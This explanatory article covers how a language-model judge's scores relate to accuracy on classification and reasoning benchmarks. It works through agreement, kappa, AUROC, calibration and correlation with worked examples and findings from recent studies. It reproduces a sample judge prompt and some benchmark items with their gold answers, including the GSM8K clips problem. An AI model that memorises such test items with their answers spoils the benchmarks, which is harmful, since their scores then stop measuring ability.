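# How scores from a language-model judge relate to accuracy on classification and reasoning benchmarks

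## What is being compared when a judge's score is set beside accuracy?

LLM-as-a-judge means prompting one language model, the judge, to evaluate an answer written by another model, the candidate. The judge often replies with a Likert score, which is a whole number on an ordered scale, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

Researchers began using language-model judges for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a travel post. They now also use them on tasks where every item has a known correct answer and an older measure, accuracy, is already available. *PEEM* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports a judge's 1-to-5 scores next to the accuracy of the same candidates. The two scores come from quite different procedures, and a candidate can do well on one and badly on the other.

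### Gold labels and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items. Its makers record one correct answer for each item, called the gold label. To mark a candidate model, a program finds the final answer in each response (a step called answer extraction) and compares it with the gold label. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of items, so 90 matches on 120 items is 75%.

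AG News tests how well a model sorts news by topic. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from a collection of 496,835 categorized articles, keeping only the four largest categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) and each article's title and short description. The test set has 1,900 items per category. *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) reprints one item, which has the title "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time" and a sentence about the swimmer's world record. The gold label is sports, and a candidate gets the point by naming that category.

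SST-2 is a sentiment test made of sentences from film reviews, labeled by human readers. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) published the original collection in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included the version with two labels, positive and negative, in *GLUE*, a set of nine language tasks, and scored it by accuracy. An invented example of a negative sentence is "two hours of fine actors waiting for a script".

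ARC consists of 7,787 science questions from school examinations, nearly always with four options. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking at it. The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the gold label is A, luster. Choosing the right option earns one point, and blind guessing scores about 25%. Recent evaluations mostly use the harder Challenge set, which contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched the web for matching sentences, and the other counted which words tend to occur together.

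GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human workers write the problems, each of which takes two to eight arithmetic steps to solve. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The steps are 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, and the gold label is 72.

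Candidate models need to write out their working on GSM8K problems. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give only the final number, the share it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A GSM8K response is therefore several sentences long, and the marking program has to find one number in it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a prompt whose worked examples end with four hash signs and then the answer. The program strips commas, currency symbols and trailing zeros before it compares numbers, and the working doesn't affect the score.

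### How a judge arrives at a score

A judge receives a prompt that contains the material to evaluate, the criteria and the scale. A short one might run like this:

> Below are a question and an answer to it. Rate the answer for correctness, completeness and quality, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Reply with a single whole number.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a similarly brief prompt to have 17 judges rate news summaries. A program takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the judge's output and retries once if it finds none. The candidate's mean score is the average of these numbers over all items.

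The meaning of a judge's score depends on the prompt, and prompts vary a good deal. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 in use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had the judge write a short explanation and then combine six qualities, including accuracy and creativity, into one score out of 10. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints a prompt with five verbal grades from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The numeric version of that prompt gives the scale as 0 to 10 in one sentence and as 1 to 10 in another. The meaning of a 4 therefore depends on how the judge interpreted its particular prompt. Measuring accuracy also involves awkward choices, mostly about how to extract answers, but 75% always means that three quarters of the answers matched.

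### One answer, marked twice

Suppose a candidate answers the question about Natalia's clips as follows: "In May Natalia sold half as many clips as in April, so she sold 48 / 2 = 24. Over the two months she sold 48 + 24 = 62 clips. The answer is 62."

The marking program extracts 62, compares it with 72 and returns 0.

A judge with the sample prompt above assesses more than the final answer. The candidate's response interprets the question correctly, uses the right steps, does the division correctly and explains everything clearly. Its only error is in the last addition. The judge may well give it a 4 for "correctness, completeness and quality" together. It might have detected the error and deducted a point, or it might never have checked the sum and deducted a point for something else, such as brevity. If the prompt allows only a number as a reply, there is no way to tell which happened.

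More detailed criteria can still leave the score open to interpretation. The rubric in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) gives 7 to 9 points out of 10 to answers that are mostly correct with minor imprecision, and 1 to 3 to answers that are mostly incorrect. It also puts correctness ahead of eloquence. The answer of 62 clips in the Natalia problem could still go in either band, because a teacher who marks the working would choose the higher one and a shopkeeper who needs to know how many clips to reorder would choose the lower.

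The mismatch can also run the other way. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Accuracy counts these as fully right, while a careful judge might give them a 2. A candidate that writes "seventy-two" in words may get 0 from a program that looks for digits and 5 from a judge, and in that case the judge's score is arguably the better measure of correctness. When a score and a gold label disagree, the judge is the first thing to suspect, but the marking program can also be at fault.

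### With the key or without it

The judge in this example was judging without the key, meaning that it saw only the question and the candidate's answer. To find the slip, it has to add 48 and 24 itself, and on a harder problem it has to work out the whole solution. If it cannot or does not do this, it has little basis for its score except how convincing the answer looks.

In judging with the key, the prompt also contains the gold label or a reference answer. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, and its judge returns 1 if the response is equivalent in meaning to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. This task is much easier than judging without the key. It is close to what the marking program does, except that the judge is more tolerant of differences in form, such as "seventy-two" for "72". The share of answers that the judge accepts is the candidate's judged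 accuracy, which can be compared directly with ordinary accuracy.

In an early experiment, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 had produced the reference answer itself beforehand, without seeing the answers being compared, so the reference could also have been wrong. Twenty trials with a model from 2023 are weak evidence for any exact rate, but the gap is wide enough that results for judges given a reference answer should not be assumed to hold for judges without one.

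### Single answers or whole models

A claim that scores "agree with accuracy" can mean that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It can also mean that more accurate models get higher average scores, which can be true even when the first is false, and vice versa.

Candidate A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and candidate B answers 60. A judge might give a 5 to everything A writes and a 4 to everything B writes, perhaps because A's prose is tidier. These scores would rank the two candidates correctly but would not help find A's ten wrong answers.

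A judge might always take off one point for a wrong answer but prefer B's style. It gives A's right answers 4 and wrong answers 3, and it gives B's right answers 5 and wrong answers 4. Within each candidate's work, it separates right from wrong perfectly. But A's mean is 3.9 and B's is 4.6, so the judge places the less accurate candidate well ahead.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the scores will be used. Someone who wants to filter out bad answers before customers see them needs scores that are reliable for individual answers. Errors on individual answers matter less to someone choosing which of two models to buy, as long as the average scores rank the models correctly.

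Zheng and colleagues studied both levels, but used human preferences instead of gold labels. On single comparisons, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Each model's win rate under GPT-4 also closely followed its win rate under human judges. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for pairs far apart in quality. Including one very weak model in a study can therefore make a judge look better than it would on a choice between two good ones.

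### Where judge scores came from, and why people use them

Before language-model judges, evaluators of free text could use human experts or word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Gu and colleagues write that experts are thorough but expensive and hard to scale, while overlap measures are quick but miss much of the meaning. Models that score correctness also existed. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained "verifiers" to estimate the probability that a GSM8K solution was right, and used them to pick the best of 100 attempts. Training a verifier required thousands of solutions already marked against gold labels, whereas a judge needs only a prompt.

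In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave LLM-as-a-judge its name and made the first systematic study of it, after they and others had tried it informally. They thought that benchmarks with fixed answers did not measure what people liked about chatbots. In their results, the base model LLaMA-13B got 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an average of 2.61 out of 10 from GPT-4 on open-ended questions. A version of the smaller Vicuna-7B, trained on about 3,000 good conversations, got only 37.3% on MMLU but 5.95 from GPT-4. The two tests used different questions, so these results don't directly compare a judge's score with accuracy on the same answers. Still, the judge's score began as a way to capture something that accuracy left out, so there is little reason to expect the two to coincide when a similar prompt is applied to the math benchmark GSM8K.

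There are still decent reasons to use a judge on these benchmarks. A candidate that reasons at length may state its answer in a form that an extraction program misses. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both a strict and a flexible extraction rule on ARC for this reason. A judge can also give partial credit, which could distinguish two candidates with 60% accuracy if one makes small slips and the other writes nonsense.

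Outside research, people more often use a judge because no labels exist. A company that sorts customer messages has no gold labels for this week's messages unless someone reads and labels them. The company wants to know how accurate the sorting is but has only the judge's scores. Benchmarks with gold labels are useful in this case because one can check what accuracy a given score corresponded to on them.

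### How current models do on the four benchmarks

When Clark and colleagues released ARC in 2018, none of the systems they tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of open models, reports a best result of 94.5% on that set. The top model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, missed 13 of the 238 questions it was given.

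Scores on GSM8K have risen faster. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning on their data. As of April 2026, the leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists 99.7% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 99.2% for GPT-5. At this level, mistakes in the benchmark start to matter, since Cobbe and colleagues could say only that fewer than 2% of the problems were seriously faulty.

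Models make more errors on the two classification tasks, even though these tasks look easier. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested two language models that are no longer the newest, with and without a few labelled examples in the prompt. The comparison also included BERT, a far smaller model that was trained further on each task.

| Model | AG News accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
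|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few examples | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 94.4% | 94.5% |

A judge is hard to test on a candidate that gets almost every problem right. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and a candidate at 99.7% gets about four of them wrong. A judge that gave every answer a 5 without reading it would be wrong about only those four. To learn whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer, researchers need candidates that give a fair number of them. Qwen3-8B, the best open model on GSM8K in the 2026 comparison, solved 81.9% of 238 problems, which leaves 43 wrong answers for a judge to find.

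## How can a five-point score be compared with a right-or-wrong label?

A gold label marks each answer as right or wrong, but a five-point Likert scale has no fixed cutoff between the two, so researchers have to choose a statistic to relate the scores to the labels. They choose different ones, and the same judge can do very well on one and only moderately well on another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, correlation and AUROC among the measures used.

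In a hypothetical example, a candidate answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 and happens to use only 2, 4 and 5.

| | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| All answers | 84 | 10 | 6 | 100 |

### The mean score

The scores add up to 472, so the mean is 4.72. The lowest possible score is 1, so putting the mean on a scale from 0 to 100% takes a subtraction as well as a division:

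rescaled mean = (mean − 1) / (5 − 1) = 3.72 / 4 = 93%

Accuracy is 80%. The 93% is a rescaled average score, though it can be mistaken for the share of correct answers. Right answers contribute 79 of the 93 points. The other 14 come from wrong answers, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 but add nothing to accuracy.

A rescaled mean can also fall below accuracy. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports average ratings for answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the answer key, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A candidate with 80% accuracy and these averages would get a rescaled mean of 65% without the key and 81% with it. The close match between 81% and the candidate's accuracy is partly coincidence, because at 50% accuracy the same judge with the key would give 56%.

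The choice of scale also affects the score. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score identical answers on 13 scales and converted all the results to a range of 0 to 100. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the mean converted score was 73.1 when the judge scored from 0 to 1 and 78.0 when it scored from 0 to 100.

A judge's mean score can equal the accuracy of the answers exactly, even if the judge tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, describe a judge that gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance. Half of all the answers are right, so the mean matches accuracy whether three quarters of the high-scoring answers are right or three quarters are wrong.

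### Agreement after a cut-off

A cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. If only a 5 counts as "correct", the judge in the example accepts 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and rejects 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

agreement = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers = (76 + 12) / 100 = 88%

The judge accepts 84 of the 100 answers, so judged accuracy is 84%. This is only 4 points above the true figure, even though the judge made 12 errors, because the 4 wrong rejections cancel half of the 8 wrong acceptances. If a score of 4 also counts as "correct", agreement falls slightly, from 88% to 86%, but judged accuracy rises to 94%. Either number is hard to use if the report doesn't also give the cut-off.

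The 88% should also be compared with the 80% that a judge would reach here by giving every answer a 5 without reading it. Separate rates for right and wrong answers make the difference between the two judges clearer. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 76 / 80 = 95%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 12 / 20 = 60%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two, which gives 77.5%. A judge that accepts everything gets 50% on this measure, whatever the candidate's accuracy.

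They also show what an imperfect judge does to comparisons between candidates. The relevant quantity is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55

A true difference in accuracy shrinks by this factor. If a second candidate had 70% accuracy and the judge's two rates stayed the same, its judged accuracy would be 78.5%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.5 points. Anyone who knows both rates can reverse the calculation, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does.

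### Cohen's kappa

Kappa measures agreement above the level that two unrelated sets of labels would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge accepts 84% of answers and the gold labels mark 80% as right. If the two were independent, both would mark an answer right 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of the time and wrong 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 70.4%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

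Chance agreement depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so kappa does too. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 95% and its specificity at 60%, and only the candidate changes.

| Candidate's accuracy | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 88% | 70% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 93% | 88% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 0.17 |

Agreement rises to 95% while kappa falls to 0.17, even though the judge hasn't changed. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning, reports two sets of ratings of one quality that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings were the same number, and there were only 28 rated items, so a few mismatches were enough to push kappa below zero.

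Collot and colleagues would drop kappa for this purpose. They argue that it was designed for two fallible annotators and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That seems right for benchmarks with reliable gold labels. Kappa does show that 88% is less impressive than it sounds, but so do sensitivity and specificity, which also show which kind of error the judge makes.

### Agreement and kappa across 21 judges

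Published agreement figures often come without any correction for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, checked how much this matters for 21 judges on three benchmarks. Their judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring one answer at a time. MT-Bench has open-ended questions labeled by human preference, JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Here are two of the judges:

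| Judge | Measure | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exact agreement | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| | Kappa | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exact agreement | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| | Kappa | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Norman and colleagues found that exact agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The two measures differed by an average of 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

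They explain the large gap on MT-Bench by its balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), which they say raise chance agreement. The kappa formula doesn't support this. Three equally common labels give chance agreement of one third, so agreement of 0.85 would mean a kappa of about 0.78.

More likely, the two figures cover different items. Exact agreement leaves out every comparison the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were left out and 66% when they were included. With chance agreement at 33%, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the figure Norman and colleagues report.

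The same level of agreement can therefore give different values of kappa, depending on how common each label is. With two equally common labels, as on RewardBench, kappa is roughly twice the agreement minus 1, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. When one label is much more common than the other, 85% agreement can be worse than chance. For example, if a candidate gets 95% of its answers right and the judge accepts 90% of all its answers, chance agreement is 86%.

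The study also gives a reason not to choose a judge of correctness by its agreement with human preferences. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the weaker JudgeBench results may understate what some of these models can do.

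### AUROC

AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 936 pairs, the scores tie in 632, and the wrong answer scores higher in 32. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (936 + 316) / 1,600 = 0.78. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from ties, mainly between the 76 right and 8 wrong answers that scored 5.

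AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Afrin and Shihab prove that it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order and the ties. Suppose a harsher judge gave 3 where the judge in the example gave 5, 2 where it gave 4, and 1 where it gave 2. The rescaled mean would fall from 93% to 45%, but AUROC would still be 0.78. If AUROC is high, someone can use the scores to put the doubtful answers at the top of a checking list, but can't tell from AUROC how many answers are wrong or where to stop checking.

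### Calibration

A five-point score can be compared with a right-or-wrong label by calculating the share of answers that are correct at each score. In the example, 90% of the answers scored 5 are correct (76 of 84), compared with 40% of those scored 4 (4 of 10) and none of the 6 scored 2. An answer scored 4 is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, which few people would guess from the score alone.

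A judge is well calibrated if the probability it gives matches the share of answers that turn out correct. A Likert score is not a probability, but rescaling makes it look like one, with 5 as 100%, 4 as 75% and 2 as 25%. The average mismatch is then:

calibration error = sum over scores of (share of answers with that score) × |share correct − rescaled score|

This comes to 0.08 for the fives, 0.035 for the fours and 0.015 for the twos, or 0.13 in total. Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between the rescaled mean and accuracy. Here the error equals that gap (93% − 80% = 13 points) because every score is too high. If some scores were too low, they would partly offset the high ones in the mean but would still add to the calibration error.

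Judges that state probabilities can also be badly off. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) collected a judge's stated probability that answer A was better than answer B for 490 pairs. When the judge gave a probability between 60% and 80% (69% on average), answer A won 46% of the time.

A calibration table does not carry over to a different candidate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 90% of the answers it scores five are right when the candidate has 80% accuracy, but only 70% are right when the candidate has 50% accuracy. A well-calibrated judge can also be useless. A judge that gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated on the candidate with 80% accuracy, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

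### Correlation

Correlation measures how closely the scores and the labels follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. With right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the usual (Pearson) formula becomes:

r = (mean score of right answers − mean score of wrong answers) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is accuracy. The example gives (4.95 − 3.80) / 0.749 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.61.

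Like AUROC, correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too generous or too strict. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports the average size of the judge's deviations alongside correlation. It checks agreement at the pass mark separately, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement there.

All the figures for the example are consistent with each other because they have different starting points. The table compares them with the figures for two other judges, one that gives every answer a 5 and one that gives right answers a 5 and wrong answers a 1.

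| Measure | Judge in the example | Always 5 | 5 if right, 1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled mean | 93% | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement (only 5 counts as correct) | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | undefined | 1 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 |

Agreement of 88% and an AUROC of 0.78 can't be compared directly because the two measures have different baselines. In this case, the judge that reads nothing gets 80% agreement and an AUROC of 0.5. It also gets the highest rescaled mean of all the judges.

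### When nearly every answer is right

Correlation becomes erratic when a candidate makes hardly any mistakes, as the best models now do on GSM8K. Take 100 answers of which 98 are right. The judge gives 93 of the right answers a 5 and the other five a 4. Everything then depends on the two wrong answers:

| Scores of the two wrong answers | Mean score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.95 | −0.03 |
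| 5 and 2 | 4.92 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 2 | 4.89 | 0.88 |

The judge appears worthless or excellent depending on two of its 100 scores. One faulty gold label could have the same effect. If all 100 answers are right, the labels don't vary, so the correlation between scores and labels is undefined.

The second effect is that the factor √(p × (1 − p)) shrinks as accuracy nears 100%, which more data will not change. If the judge in the main example kept scoring right and wrong answers exactly as before, its correlation would be 0.61 for a candidate with 80% accuracy and 0.42 for one with 99%. Test designers call this range restriction, meaning that correlations weaken when the things measured hardly differ.

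AUROC's expected value doesn't depend on the mix of labels, which is why Collot and colleagues prefer it to measures that do. But an estimate based on only two wrong answers is still almost useless. In the three rows above, AUROC would be 0.47, 0.74 and 1.

### Consistency is a different matter

All the measures so far need gold labels. A judge's consistency can be measured without them, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29 because it repeated its mistakes too. It also favored the answer in one position, which won about 69% of comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the figure should have been 50%.

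Other label-free statistics come from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tried three of them on short science answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each of ten checklist points. The answers had been written so that the correct, or gold, verdicts were known in advance. Zhu computed the statistics on Haiku's verdicts and then on the gold verdicts.

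| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index, pass mark of 5 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy, pass mark of 5 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual pass/fail accuracy, pass mark of 5 | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 measures internal consistency, or how far answers that satisfy one checklist point tend to satisfy the others:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of q(1 − q) / v)

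In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of checklist points, q is the share of answers credited with a given point, and v is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge. Even a perfect judge gets 0.52 on these answers, so the judge can't be blamed for that value, which would normally suggest a poor test. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% produced a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

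Of the other two statistics, the dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would still pass if the checklist were a different sample of possible points. Neither measures the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision, though both look as if they do. In this table, both are higher for the real judge than for the perfect one.

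Zhu tested one judge on 180 usable answers, so the exact values may not carry over to other judges. The main argument doesn't depend on those values, because statistics from one judge with one prompt cannot separate the judge's errors from differences among the answers. With gold labels, Zhu could separate the two, and found that the judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were there.

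## How well do scores follow correctness when the judge is given the right answer?

A judge that is given the right answer mainly has to compare it with the answer being graded, and current models are good at this. In the studies below, capable judges that answer yes or no misjudge roughly 1% to 6% of answers. Judges that rate answers on a scale also usually rate right answers above wrong ones, but their ratings are harder to relate to accuracy.

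### Seventeen judges on GPQA and AIME

Kim and colleagues, who compared the thirteen scales mentioned earlier, used a prompt much like the sample prompt in the first section, but they included the reference answer whenever the benchmark has one.

GPT-5-mini answered 448 GPQA questions and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Seventeen judges rated the 568 answers, and the table shows eight of the judges. The "gap" is the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones, after conversion to a range of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of answers whose converted score moved by more than 10 points when the judge used a scale of 0.74 to 1.48 instead of 0 to 5.

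| Judge | AUROC | Gap | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 75.1 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 82.9 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 69.3 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 80.8 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.898 | 44.7 | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 23.9 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 48.9 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 11.2 | 99.1% |

GPT-5.4 did best. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.696, which is poor for a judge that can see the correct answer. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the three Qwen3 judges, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all scored between 0.84 and 0.85.

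A judge can be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones and still score the wrong ones only slightly lower. Llama-3.1-70B has a higher AUROC than Qwen3-8B, but the gap between its average scores for right and wrong answers is only half as large. On a scale of 0 to 5, Llama scored wrong answers an average of just 1.2 points lower than right ones, while GPT-5.4 scored them 3.8 points lower. Someone who reads Llama's scores without knowing this would think the wrong answers were nearly as good as the right ones.

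An AUROC of 0.934 is a little disappointing for a task that looks like simple comparison. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the prompt, which covers completeness and quality as well as correctness, so a right answer that shows little working can lose marks. Labelling errors may also contribute. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they marked the 568 answers right or wrong, and a faulty marking program would lower the AUROC of even a perfect judge.

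They also don't state which scale the AUROC is for, although the gap is for the 0 to 5 scale. This hardly matters for Qwen3.7-Plus, because its scores barely changed between the two scales. But nearly every score from the Llama judges changed, and the order of the answers may have changed too.

The paper gives no accuracy for the 568 answers either, so a direct comparison with the mean score is impossible. Its other figures narrow the possibilities only a little, because the mean score depends on accuracy in this way:

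accuracy = (mean score − mean score of wrong answers) / gap

GPT-5-mini's ratings of these answers on the 0-to-5 scale averaged 76 when converted to a 100-point scale, and right answers averaged 69 points more than wrong ones. If right answers averaged 100, wrong ones averaged 31 and accuracy was 65%. If right answers averaged 90, wrong ones averaged 21 and accuracy was 80%. The mean score could therefore be 11 points above accuracy or 4 points below it, and the published results are not enough to determine which.

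### Changing only the scale

In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini rated its own answers to six benchmarks on all thirteen scales. GPQA, AIME and MATH-500 (500 competition problems) have short gold answers. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Arena-Hard consists of open-ended requests.

Five of the scales start at zero and end at 5, 10, 50, 100 or 1,000. The others are 0 to 1, 3 to 15, 0.3 to 0.7, −5 to 5, −5 to 2, 0.74 to 1.48, −3.7 to 8.9 and −2.35 to 7.85. Nobody would choose most of these for real work, but they test whether a judge adjusts to the range it is given. Here are the mean converted scores for six of the thirteen:

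| Scale | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 69.7 | 77.8 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 67.4 | 73.1 | 94.9 |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 68.7 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 89.9 |

On the three benchmarks with short gold answers, the five scales ranging from 0-to-5 to 0-to-1,000 gave means within 1.6 points of each other, so the choice among them has little effect on the mean. The common 0-to-1 scale is riskier because it lowered the mean by more than 4 points on GPQA.

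Changing the scale moved individual scores more than it moved the means. Switching from the 0-to-5 scale to any of the other four ordinary scales changed between 5% and 10% of the scores on these benchmarks by more than 10 points. Switching to the 0-to-1 scale changed 21% of the scores on both GPQA and AIME by that much. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the same scale would have measured.

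Scores moved less on tasks with a checkable answer. Kim and colleagues added two more open-ended benchmarks and compared four tasks of each kind. Averaged over the twelve alternative scales, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the checkable tasks and 19.9% on the open-ended ones. This fits the idea that a clear standard of correctness leaves less to the judge's discretion.

The largest shifts come from the marks the judge favors on each scale. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it treats a round number as the top mark. But 7.0 is 80% of the way up that scale, so answers it probably judged fully correct get 80 out of 100 after rescaling. On a scale of 3.7 to 4.7, its most common mark was 4.6, which becomes 90.

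An explicit instruction mostly stops unusual score ranges from distorting the results. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and something in between for partial correctness. With the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500 and from 83.5% to 22.5% on GPQA. Giving the judge a list of the permitted marks helped less. They tried the instruction on only three unusual ranges, but it adds only one sentence to the prompt and would do no harm on a normal scale.

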